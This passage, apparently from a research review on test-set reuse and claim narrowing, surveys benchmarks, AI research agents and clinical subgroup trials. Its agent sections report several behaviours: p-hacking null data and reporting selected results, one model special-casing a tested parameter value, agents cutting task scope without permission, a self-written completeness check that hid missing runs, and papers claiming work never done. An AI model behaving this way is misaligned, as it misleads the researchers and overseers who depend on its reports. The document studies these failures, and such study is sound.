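| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About one in five best-of-K promotions was false, but the final system was as good as the one REUSE produced. Someone who only wants a better system may not care much about the false promotions, since later improvements outweigh them, but an evaluator who published each promotion as a finding would have published 75 false findings.

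The experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. Equal shares also produced no false promotions, even though that rule ignores how earlier results influence later candidates. But it rarely promoted anything. For the same overall 5%, REUSE gives each first-round candidate 50 times the allowance, so it can accept big early improvements that equal shares would miss. With 10,000 test items, equal shares nearly caught up, with a final gain of 6.90 points against 7.19 for REUSE.

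With best-of-K, the larger reused test set overstated the final gain by 0.15 points, down from 0.43, but the number of false promotions hardly changed, falling from 75 to 71.

### Why old benchmarks still work

Image recognition provided an early large-scale check on test-set reuse. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade developing models against two sets of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

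The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause the drop in accuracy on the new test sets. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Instead, they lost the least on CIFAR-10, where the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest new pictures.

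A follow-up study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions compared scores on the reused public data with scores on private data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that entries' public rankings predicted their private rankings remarkably well, a result that deeply surprised its authors.

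In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each type of model, they chose settings from 30 options using either separate data or the test set. Tuning on the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources of chance, such as how they split the data. Rankings stayed almost the same when they tuned every model that way. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed earlier tuning experiments and found no harm from overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs.

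Reusing a test set can leave model rankings intact because it raises every model's score by a similar amount. Fregonara and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned elsewhere. The narrowing loop is similarly unfair because reuse raises the score of the best-looking claim but not the fixed threshold the evaluator compares it with.

Benchmarks are also much larger than many evaluations. If each family gets 80 attempts with the tool and 80 without, the best of five useless families shows an average gain of 9.2 points. With 5,000 of each, the gain falls to about 1.2 points, which wouldn't matter much on a leaderboard where models differ by 10. But the chance that the loop passes a false claim stays between 11.9% and 22.6%, because the threshold shrinks along with the standard error. The false promotions in the REUSE experiment followed the same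 pattern. The benchmark studies are good evidence that reuse rarely inflates scores by much, but they don't show that it's safe to claim a gain above zero after several tries.

### Short strategies

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested an explanation for these results that builds on Arora and Zhang's work. A strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about the particular items in a test set. The number of short descriptions is limited, so researchers can correct for all of them at once.

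AI agents make this easy to test because researchers can start a new one with no memory of earlier work. Bertran and colleagues had a Claude agent develop models on eight datasets, using its scores on a validation set to decide what to try next. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent then tried to match the result using only that summary and the training data. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record. One strategy for training a language model still worked when summarised in 16 tokens but failed at 8, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

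They also tried telling the first agent only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, it did as well as an agent that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents apparently didn't need the detailed scores that make overfitting possible.

This kind of feedback also makes the histories easy to count. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh. With 5,000 validation items, the basic guarantee is accurate to within 4.7 points for the seventh model and 2.4 points for the first. On the five datasets where the guarantee applied, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

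The limit on improvements matters because, as *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves, a search can inflate its score even if it learns only which of two candidates did better, provided it can adapt its program to individual test items. An answer that could easily go either way reveals more than one that is nearly always "no", so the evaluator who hears only "refused" learns little.

Bertran and colleagues then tested whether their method could detect overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 recorded points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. New agents working from 128-token summaries failed to match the validation score at any of these 38 points. They also failed at 6 of the other 64.

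That is a demanding test of the theory but a crude form of overfitting, since many of the agents trained on the validation examples. A narrowed claim is much harder to catch this way because it's always short. Five yes-or-no answers can specify any of the 31 groups of families, and "the tool helps in family A" would fit easily into 32 tokens whether or not it was true. A short description limits the possible exaggeration to a few standard errors, but that can be more than 20 points in an evaluation with 80 attempts on each side.

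Bertran and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have seen validation data during its original training, in which case information could reach the agent without passing through the summary or the restricted feedback. They found no sign of this, but suggest checking more directly with datasets collected after the model's training ended.

### Many ways to be best

The Ladder protects a leaderboard that reports one score, because new records become rare. AI evaluations often report several scores, for different tasks or for safety and cost, and users can weight them differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied what happens when a benchmark has to identify the best model under any weighting.

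Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The first is best for a user who cares only about the first task, the second for one who cares about both equally, and the third for one who cares only about the second task. If developers submit them one after another, each sets a new record by a clear margin, and the benchmark has to reveal something about its hidden data each time. The number of models that can each be best for some user grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

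Allouah and Duchi proved that this can remove the Ladder's advantage. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. When the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with the square root of k in the worst case, as it does for adaptive questions in general. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but makes the square root about 32 times larger.

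Allouah and Duchi then attacked snapshots of four real language model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. They submitted thousands of random "routers", each of which sends some prompts to one existing model and the rest to another. They then combined the routers by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt combined random guesses. They counted a false winner whenever the combined router came first on the reused data but not on separate data.

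The attack produced a false winner in 95.2% of trials on average when the leaderboard published the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the average was 48.5%. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, a benchmark from Stanford, where the rate was 99.2% with task scores published and 0.8% with only overall records published.

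These attacks show what someone could do on purpose, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers and combine them by vote. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. They suggest that, among real models, the best one may change much less often than the theory allows, as would happen if a better model were usually better at most tasks.

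The evaluator's five families are also five criteria, and dropping a family means giving it a weight of zero. As long as the tool stays the same, the 31 groups cover every claim of this kind. But if the evaluator also modifies the tool after each refusal, using the family scores to decide what to change, they submit a new system each time. The 31 groups then no longer cover everything they might test, and they are in the situation Allouah and Duchi describe.

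Gallego's experiments show that a search can go wrong in this situation even when no one is attacking the benchmark. Three leading language models from early 2026 repeatedly rewrote small graphics-processor programs to make them faster. The models received detailed results for several test settings, and the search kept each version that improved the overall score. Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on those settings, 16 did not improve similarly on a setting Gallego had held back. Two of those 16 failures were harmless because the hardware left no room for more speed.

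Nobody had told the models to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for the only value of a parameter that the tests used. The program ran about eight times faster than the original at that value, but 10% slower on the held-back setting. The held-back setting differed in kind from the others, like the harder pictures in the new ImageNet test, so this isn't quite the overfitting that adaptive data analysis describes. The broader claim of a speedup failed, but the claim "faster on the settings we measured" was true.

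The instructions for three tasks accidentally mentioned the held-back setting, and four of the winning programs contained code written specifically for it. Those four passed the final check easily. When Gallego removed the mention and reran the searches, the special code no longer appeared.

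## What researchers and AI agents do after a claim fails

These error rates matter more in practice if evaluators often narrow a failed claim and test it again, and if registered plans don't stop them from doing so. Evidence about human researchers is indirect because their published articles rarely show what they tried first. AI agents leave detailed logs, and researchers can run the same agent again on different data to see what it would have done.

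### How closely researchers keep to their plans

The journal *Psychological Science* published its first articles with a badge for pre-registration in 2015. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected all 23 articles that had earned the badge by November 2017 and their 38 pre-registered plans. They had to exclude 11 plans, four because they couldn't be sure which document was the final version and seven because basic details were missing, usually the statistical analysis. Nobody had reviewed the plans before the journal awarded the badges.

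Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose, and nine of those disclosed none of their changes.

Some of the changes were trivial, such as when one team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so. Other changes could easily affect a result. Twelve studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 had them in the statistical analysis. These counts are probably too low, because Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague and ignored anything the article labelled exploratory.

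*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 registrations with the articles that followed and found that half the studies left out a registered hypothesis. Of the studies it could assess, 57% contained a hypothesis that wasn't in the registration, and 18% contained one that had changed direction. This comparison can't show whether a claim changed because a test had failed. A researcher who dropped a failed claim and reported a narrower one would be counted as making one omission and one addition, but so would a researcher who cut a dull hypothesis to save space and added another because a reviewer asked for it.

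It's also unclear how much registration restrains researchers. Vaccaro cites early evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers had less freedom. *Preregistration in practice*, which compared registered and unregistered psychology studies, found no robust evidence that registration prevents p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result) or HARKing. The registered studies did typically have larger samples, which helps indirectly because a true claim is less likely to fail when tested with more data.

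Researchers can disclose their changes in separate lists, footnotes or tables that set out the changes for each research question, as Willroth and Atherton (2024) have done. The evaluator in the running example could use such a table to show the four refusals next to the claim about family A.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Researchers increasingly leave the analysis to coding agents, language models that can read files and run code. In a survey from early 2026, 39% of economists said they used such agents regularly. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), who cite the survey in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what the agents do with data that contain no effect.

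Researchers simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme that had no effect on any of the outcomes measured. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes, such as employment and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked an AI agent for a "compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and encouraged it to explore the data. They also told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

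Claude Opus 5.5 reported a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. An honest test of one claim chosen beforehand would have produced such a result about 5% of the time.

Choosing the best of the 18 outcomes isn't enough to explain the highest rates. If the outcomes were independent, at least one would be significant in about 60% of trials. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. The agents could run that many because they could also choose which participants to include and what to adjust for.

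A model might behave unusually on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published experiments. They shuffled the labels showing which participants had received the treatment, or invented a treatment nobody had received, so any effect would be due to chance. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

These agents had no registered claim, so they weren't strictly narrowing one that had failed. But they had the same freedom as the evaluator, and one agent used it in much the same way. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey data from 46 countries and a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran the same analysis on six survey questions. All six estimates were negative, meaning less support for welfare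 where there were more immigrants. The agent reported the result for the question about government responsibility for the unemployed (p = 0.0123) because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, the agent called the other analyses a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

### Replaying the agent

Nobody can know what an improvising evaluator would have done with different results, but researchers can find out what an agent would have done by running it again. Gunsilius and colleagues turned this into a correction for the p-value:

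1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and leaves behind the code for its analysis.
2. The researchers draw many smaller samples from the data, often a tenth of the original size. They never include the same person twice in a sample, because an agent might notice the duplicates and behave differently.
3. They run the saved code on each sample and sort the samples into two groups. In the favourable group, the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. In the other group, it is larger.
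4. They give samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and record how often each copy chooses the same analysis.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the results didn't influence its choice and the p-value stands. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value is too small. The correction multiplies it by

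λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result is favourable) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

Both rates are for data in which the null hypothesis is true. In the running example, suppose the evaluator always reports the best of the five families. If the tool is useless, family A comes first 20% of the time overall, and about 97% of the time when its p-value is 0.0134 or lower. So λ is about 4.9 and the corrected p-value is 0.065, which matches the earlier figure for the best of five useless families. If the evaluator had registered family A, they would have reported it whatever the results, so λ would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.0134.

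In the immigration example, the agent chose its original analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and in 32 of 500 others (6.4%). Favourable samples are rare under the null hypothesis, so the overall rate is about 6.5%. Dividing 15.8% by 6.5% gives a λ of 2.4, which raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The agent had selected its result, but the result remained significant after the correction.

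Because the number of replays is limited, Gunsilius and colleagues count a result as significant only if an upper limit for the corrected p-value is below 0.05. They compared this replay test with the p-values that GPT-6-Luna reported, including on simulated trials where the programme raised employment.

| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant by the replay test | Significant by a test chosen beforehand |
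|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Data from three real studies, no effect | 97% | 5.9% | about 5% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The replay test removes nearly all the excess false positives. But when the effect is the smaller one, the test misses it in half the trials, compared with about a fifth for a researcher who had registered the right outcome. In the simulated trials with no effect, the typical λ was 17 to 19, about what an evaluator would get by always reporting the best of 20 independent families.

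The method can be slow. One application took 3,000 replays, and in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The method also requires the agent to choose the original analysis again in at least some replays. In 19 of 99 simulated trials it never did, so there was nothing to base an estimate on. The formal guarantee assumes that results from small samples influence the agent much as results from the full data do.

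Replaying an agent's narrowing loop also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without being influenced by the data. If the agent runs the whole loop from a single prompt, researchers can replay it. But if an evaluator reads the first refusal and then tells the agent to try family A, the evaluator made part of the choice, and replaying the agent won't reproduce that part.

### The agents' own corrections

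Agents often notice that they have run many tests and adjust for them without anyone asking. Gunsilius and colleagues found three problems with these adjustments. The most basic is that the agents count the wrong thing.

One example uses data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. GPT-6.1-Sol was asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses that could be justified, and it reported a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 analyses it had run and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised the p-value to 0.70.

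As with the evaluator's 31 possible claims, a valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, not just those it ran. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on smaller samples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and it reported 129 different analyses across all the replays. The agent's list of 26 is therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, but correcting for it would still make the result non-significant. Correcting for as few as 38 analyses would raise the p-value to 1. The replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

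In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings for multiple testing. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, typically for more than 300 tests. No agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its main finding. The opening of the written report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent, so someone who read only the opening would usually have seen just the uncorrected value.

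The agents' corrections discarded real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time but corrected for multiple tests in only 40. Its reports kept 30 of the 49 effects, while correcting for how it selected that analysis would have kept 39.

### When agents decline to search

Agents don't always pick the most significant result. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about equally likely to choose an analysis whether or not its result looked good. In one run, after evidently taking about 30 looks at the data, it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have been following a study it remembered. Gunsilius and colleagues checked this by disguising the data, and Claude still showed no significant sign of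 selecting analyses by their results.

GPT-6-Luna responded differently to the same request. It chose each employment measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. It also favoured one measure, using it 39% of the time even when another gave a more significant result. Its choices therefore reflected both the results and its judgment of which analysis was sensible.

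Claude didn't show the same restraint in the simulated trials, where the same model reported a significant result 74% of the time. The prompt wording may have contributed, since the minimum-wage prompt openly called for statistical strength, while the trial prompt called for something "compelling" and "defensible". But the datasets also differed, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

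*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, a more explicit instruction to consider several defensible approaches and select the result that best matched the hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, which could easily be chance. The instruction did change Claude Code's written verdicts, though its estimates hardly changed. In one run, an agent loosened its threshold to use a result with p = 0.10, much as an evaluator might loosen the standard after a claim fails.

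Results like these can go out of date within months. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents took on pro- or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in 98% of the trials with no effect, so an agent that resists one kind of pressure can evidently still give in to another.

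*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026) for the finding that automated research systems often p-hack without human direction.

### Fifteen rounds of review

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing the narrowing loop, because their agents began with ambitious claims and revised them after repeated rejections. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and the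 original authors graded the final versions.

The AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. When it criticised the soundness of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. David Africa, an author of the original personas paper, noted that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". That agent had planned to show that trained traits carry over to new behaviour, but dropped the claim after an early test found nothing. It built a different paper and ran stronger experiments when the reviewer demanded them, but a comparison with a rival method overturned its new main claim. Given an extra day, it tried one more method, recorded that this had failed too, and stopped.

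The AI reviewer accepted nothing, so the loop produced no false positive. But both final papers were poor, and the original authors rejected them too, so Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. The agents also had a more lenient reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

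Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing, and found no significant reward hacking of this kind. The agents gave up marketable claims and reported negative results, although most of the collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to p-hack or cherry-pick. Subagents invented or misreported results on five occasions, but the main agent caught the errors each time.

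Some of the coauthors thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, since it's an easy way to finish a paper. The others used the term only when an agent deceived the reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported claim. The experiment also required the agents to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up failures.

Reporting each failure honestly didn't make the conclusions sound. The agent working on data shifts tried several detection methods, dismissed them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had retreated from its original goal, but its new claim was far broader than a few failed attempts could support. Africa thought the results in the other paper clearly came from choices made after the fact.

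Two papers are a small sample, but another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup, had many of the same problems. The agent in that run registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

### Narrowing without permission

Agents appeared less honest in a larger benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers and listed the conditions each study had to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check.

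Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 attempts. In 21 they found "self-directed scope reduction", where the agent, without permission, replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. They accept that a researcher may have good reason to do this, but here the scientists had set the objective. In 34 attempts, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it.

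An agent can also reduce its task without realising it. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical methods at two settings, but its code ran them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that the work was complete, using the list of experiments it had launched instead of its original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished. The agent relied on this report in later reviews, and the four missing experiments were never run.

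The integrity failures are harder to reconcile with Kirgis and colleagues' findings. They saw Claude Opus 4.8 report its failures honestly, but it failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in Lee and colleagues' study. This is partly because Lee and colleagues used a much stricter standard. A paper failed if it broke any integrity condition, and the conditions covered careless mismatches as well as deception. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, in 90 papers, but 68 papers also claimed work that the agent had never completed. In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development, which spoils a holdout in the same way as adaptive reuse.

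Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. Still, such mismatches would undermine the replay correction, which assumes that an agent accurately describes the analysis it ran. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check the descriptions when a weaker one does the analysis.

### Registration templates for AI experiments

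Two recent schemes adapt pre-registration to AI. One is Vaccaro's template for experiments on how AI agents behave. She argues for it with a simulation that measured anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick combinations that showed the effect in three different models and present the selected result as robust.

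The template requires the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, and rules for excluding unusable answers. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts they tried before registering, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

This rule, which covers pilot tests and development before a registration, comes close to requiring a log of refused versions. If the evaluator registered a second study on family A, the first study would be part of its history. The refusal would have shaped the new hypothesis, so the evaluator should report the refusal. The template also requires researchers to state which analyses test a hypothesis and which generate one. A narrowed claim from a failed test is exploratory by that standard. To present it as confirmed, the evaluator would have to specify it in a new registration and test it again.

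In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a protocol for AI evaluations of any kind, aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams. They complain that large developers, in the reports they publish with new models, give very little information about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. Under the protocol, evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, and write and register a plan before going further. They document and justify any later departures from the plan.

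Under the protocol, evaluators can return to an earlier stage at any time, and a first round of results may lead them to refine their goals, which starts a new cycle. If the evaluator treats "the tool helps in family A" as a refined goal, the narrowed claim goes through planning and registration again before it is tested. If the evaluator instead goes back a stage within the same cycle, they must document and justify the change as a departure from the existing plan. Either way, a reader should be able to see that the original claim came first and why it changed.

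Registering a new test or documenting a departure from the registered plan does not by itself lower the error rate, but it gives readers a record of the number of tries, which they need to calculate that rate.

This depends on evaluators keeping proper records, and agents may be worse at that than psychologists. Lee and colleagues required several kinds of supporting file, including plans timestamped before the evaluation and records of attempted work. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were inadequate.

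## Whether narrowed claims hold up on new data

Only a test on new data can show whether the claim that finally passed is true, even if there is a complete record of the claims that were rejected. Medicine has the clearest examples, because companies and researchers have sometimes run a large new trial to test a claim that came from a subgroup of an earlier trial.

### Three treatments that got a second trial

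Amlodipine is a blood pressure drug from a class that doctors suspected of harming people with heart failure. The first PRAISE trial, described in *Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure*, gave 1,153 patients either amlodipine or a placebo. Overall, the drug made no clear difference to the main outcome, which combined deaths with hospital stays for major cardiovascular events. According to NEJM Clinician (1996), 63% of the patients had ischemic heart failure, which is caused by poor blood supply to the heart. These patients did equally well on amlodipine and placebo. In the others, amlodipine cut deaths by 46% (p < 0.001), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation-1* (2010).

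This result was much stronger than family A's. The researchers had planned to compare the two groups and had randomised each separately. The one-sided p-value, half the two-sided one, is below 0.0005, so the result would have passed even the 0.0008 threshold that allows for all 31 claims in the running example.

PRAISE-2 tested the narrowed claim on 1,654 patients with non-ischemic heart failure. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths with amlodipine and 262 with the placebo. The estimated death rate was 9% higher with the drug, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 8% lower to 29% higher, which rules out anything like the original benefit. Combining the non-ischemic patients from both trials gave a death rate only 3% lower with amlodipine, even though this included the lucky first result. The investigators presented their findings at a conference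 in 2000 (Relias Media, *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000*), but the full paper came out 13 years later.

The second case is interferon gamma-1b, which InterMune sold as Actimmune. *A placebo-controlled trial of interferon gamma-1b in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Raghu, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested it on 330 people with a fatal scarring of the lungs. The drug had no significant effect on the main outcome, how long patients lived without the disease getting worse. Survival looked somewhat better with the drug (p = 0.08), especially in patients with mild-to-moderate disease. In August 2002, InterMune issued a press release subheaded "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients With Mild to Moderate Disease" (quoted in Medindia's *Former InterMune CEO W Scott Harkonen Indicted for Wire Fraud*).

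InterMune then paid for INSPIRE, a trial of the narrower claim. King, Albera and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, enrolled 826 patients with mild-to-moderate loss of lung function and gave two-thirds of them interferon. They stopped the trial early, after 15% of patients on interferon and 13% on placebo had died. The estimated death rate was 15% higher with interferon, a difference that chance could easily explain.

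Prosecutors charged InterMune's former chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, over the press release. In 2009 a jury convicted him of wire fraud but acquitted him of misbranding the drug (The Pharma Letter, *Former Biotech CEO Harkonen convicted of wire fraud*, 2009). He was sentenced to six months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $20,000 fine (Fierce Biotech, *Ex-CEO of InterMune sentenced in fraud case*). Steven Goodman, who also objects to adjusting for multiple tests, told Grens in *Criminal Hype* that if the same rule applied to scientists, "a sizable proportion of them might be in jail today". As in Mayo's story of Dr. Hack, Harkonen's offence was in the announcement, not in searching for a subgroup.

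The third treatment combines isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, two drugs that widen blood vessels. Researchers reanalyzed an old heart failure trial and found that mortality among its 180 Black patients was 47% lower with the combination, a result that *Heart Failure in African-Americans* calls nearly incredible. Cardiologists treated such subgroup findings as exploratory, according to the American College of Cardiology's *African-American Heart Failure Trial* (2010). The new trial, A-HeFT, gave 1,050 Black patients either the combination or a placebo on top of standard treatment. *Combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine in blacks with heart failure* (2004) reports that the trial ended early because 10.2% of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2% of those on the combination.

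| Treatment | Narrowed claim | Deaths in the first subgroup | Patients in the second trial | Death rate in the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | Helps in non-ischemic heart failure | 46% lower | 1,654 | 9% higher (not significant) |
| Interferon gamma-1b | Helps in mild-to-moderate lung scarring | 70% lower (press release) | 826 | 15% higher (not significant) |
| Isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine | Helps Black patients with heart failure | 47% lower | 1,050 | 43% lower |

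It would have been hard to tell from the first results which finding would hold up. Amlodipine and the isosorbide combination showed almost the same benefit, and amlodipine had the better evidence because its subgroup was planned and larger. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* gives another reason not to trust a small p-value. In a trial of surgery to clear the neck arteries, the benefit appeared to depend on patients' birth month (p < 0.001). The review concludes that the best test of a subgroup finding is whether it appears again in data that nobody had seen when the researchers specified it.

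A-HeFT showed that the combination helps Black patients, but it enrolled nobody else, so it couldn't test whether other patients benefit less. New attempts in family A could likewise confirm that the tool helps there, but not that it fails to help elsewhere.

### How often it happens

Three cases can show that narrowed claims sometimes fail and sometimes hold up, but they are weak evidence of how often each happens. People remember these trials because the results were dramatic. Companies also choose which subgroups to test in an expensive second trial, presumably favouring those that look most promising or profitable.

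Researchers usually don't test a narrowed claim again. In *Replication and Impact of Positive Secondary Findings*, Rashedi, Zahedi Tajrishi and colleagues examined 435 cardiovascular trials that three leading journals published between 2014 and 2019. Of these, 174 missed their main outcome, but 93 of those still reported a benefit in a subgroup or on another outcome. By the end of 2024, the secondary findings from only two of the 93 had led to new trials, while those from 12 had contributed to changes in recommendations by doctors' organisations.

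Across medicine more widely, the abstracts of 64 randomised trials contained 117 subgroup claims, 46 of which had statistical support for a difference between subgroups. By mid-2016, researchers had directly retested five of the 46, and none held up. That is discouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if 45% of such claims could survive a retest, five in a row would fail about 5% of the time.

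Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, describe five stroke treatments that failed overall but seemed to help a subgroup, and were then tested again in patients similar to that subgroup. Four of the second trials found no significant benefit. The fifth stopped early and its results were never published. Bath and colleagues know of no stroke trial in which retesting a subgroup this way has worked, though they chose their examples to illustrate the problem and didn't search systematically.

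The unpublished trial tested piracetam. In the first piracetam trial, the researchers had planned a separate analysis of patients treated within six hours, which found no significant benefit. They then moved the limit to seven hours, where the result looked better but still wasn't significant (p = 0.07), and based the second trial on that result. In the first clomethiazole trial, patients with severe strokes had 38% lower odds of a poor outcome if they received the drug. In the second, their odds were 23% higher, though this could have been chance.

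Bath and colleagues recommend following up a subgroup result only if the researchers defined the subgroup beforehand, tested few others, and have a plausible explanation for why the treatment works there and not elsewhere. The benefit in the subgroup should also be significant, as should an interaction test, which checks whether the treatment's effect differs between subgroups. The evaluator's claim about family A would fail the interaction test, since chance could easily explain the spread of the five gains. Three of the stroke trials passed an ordinary interaction test with p-values between 0.02 and 0.033, but correcting for the number of subgroups they examined would have required p-values below 0.005. Given the earlier error rates, their later failures are roughly what one would expect.

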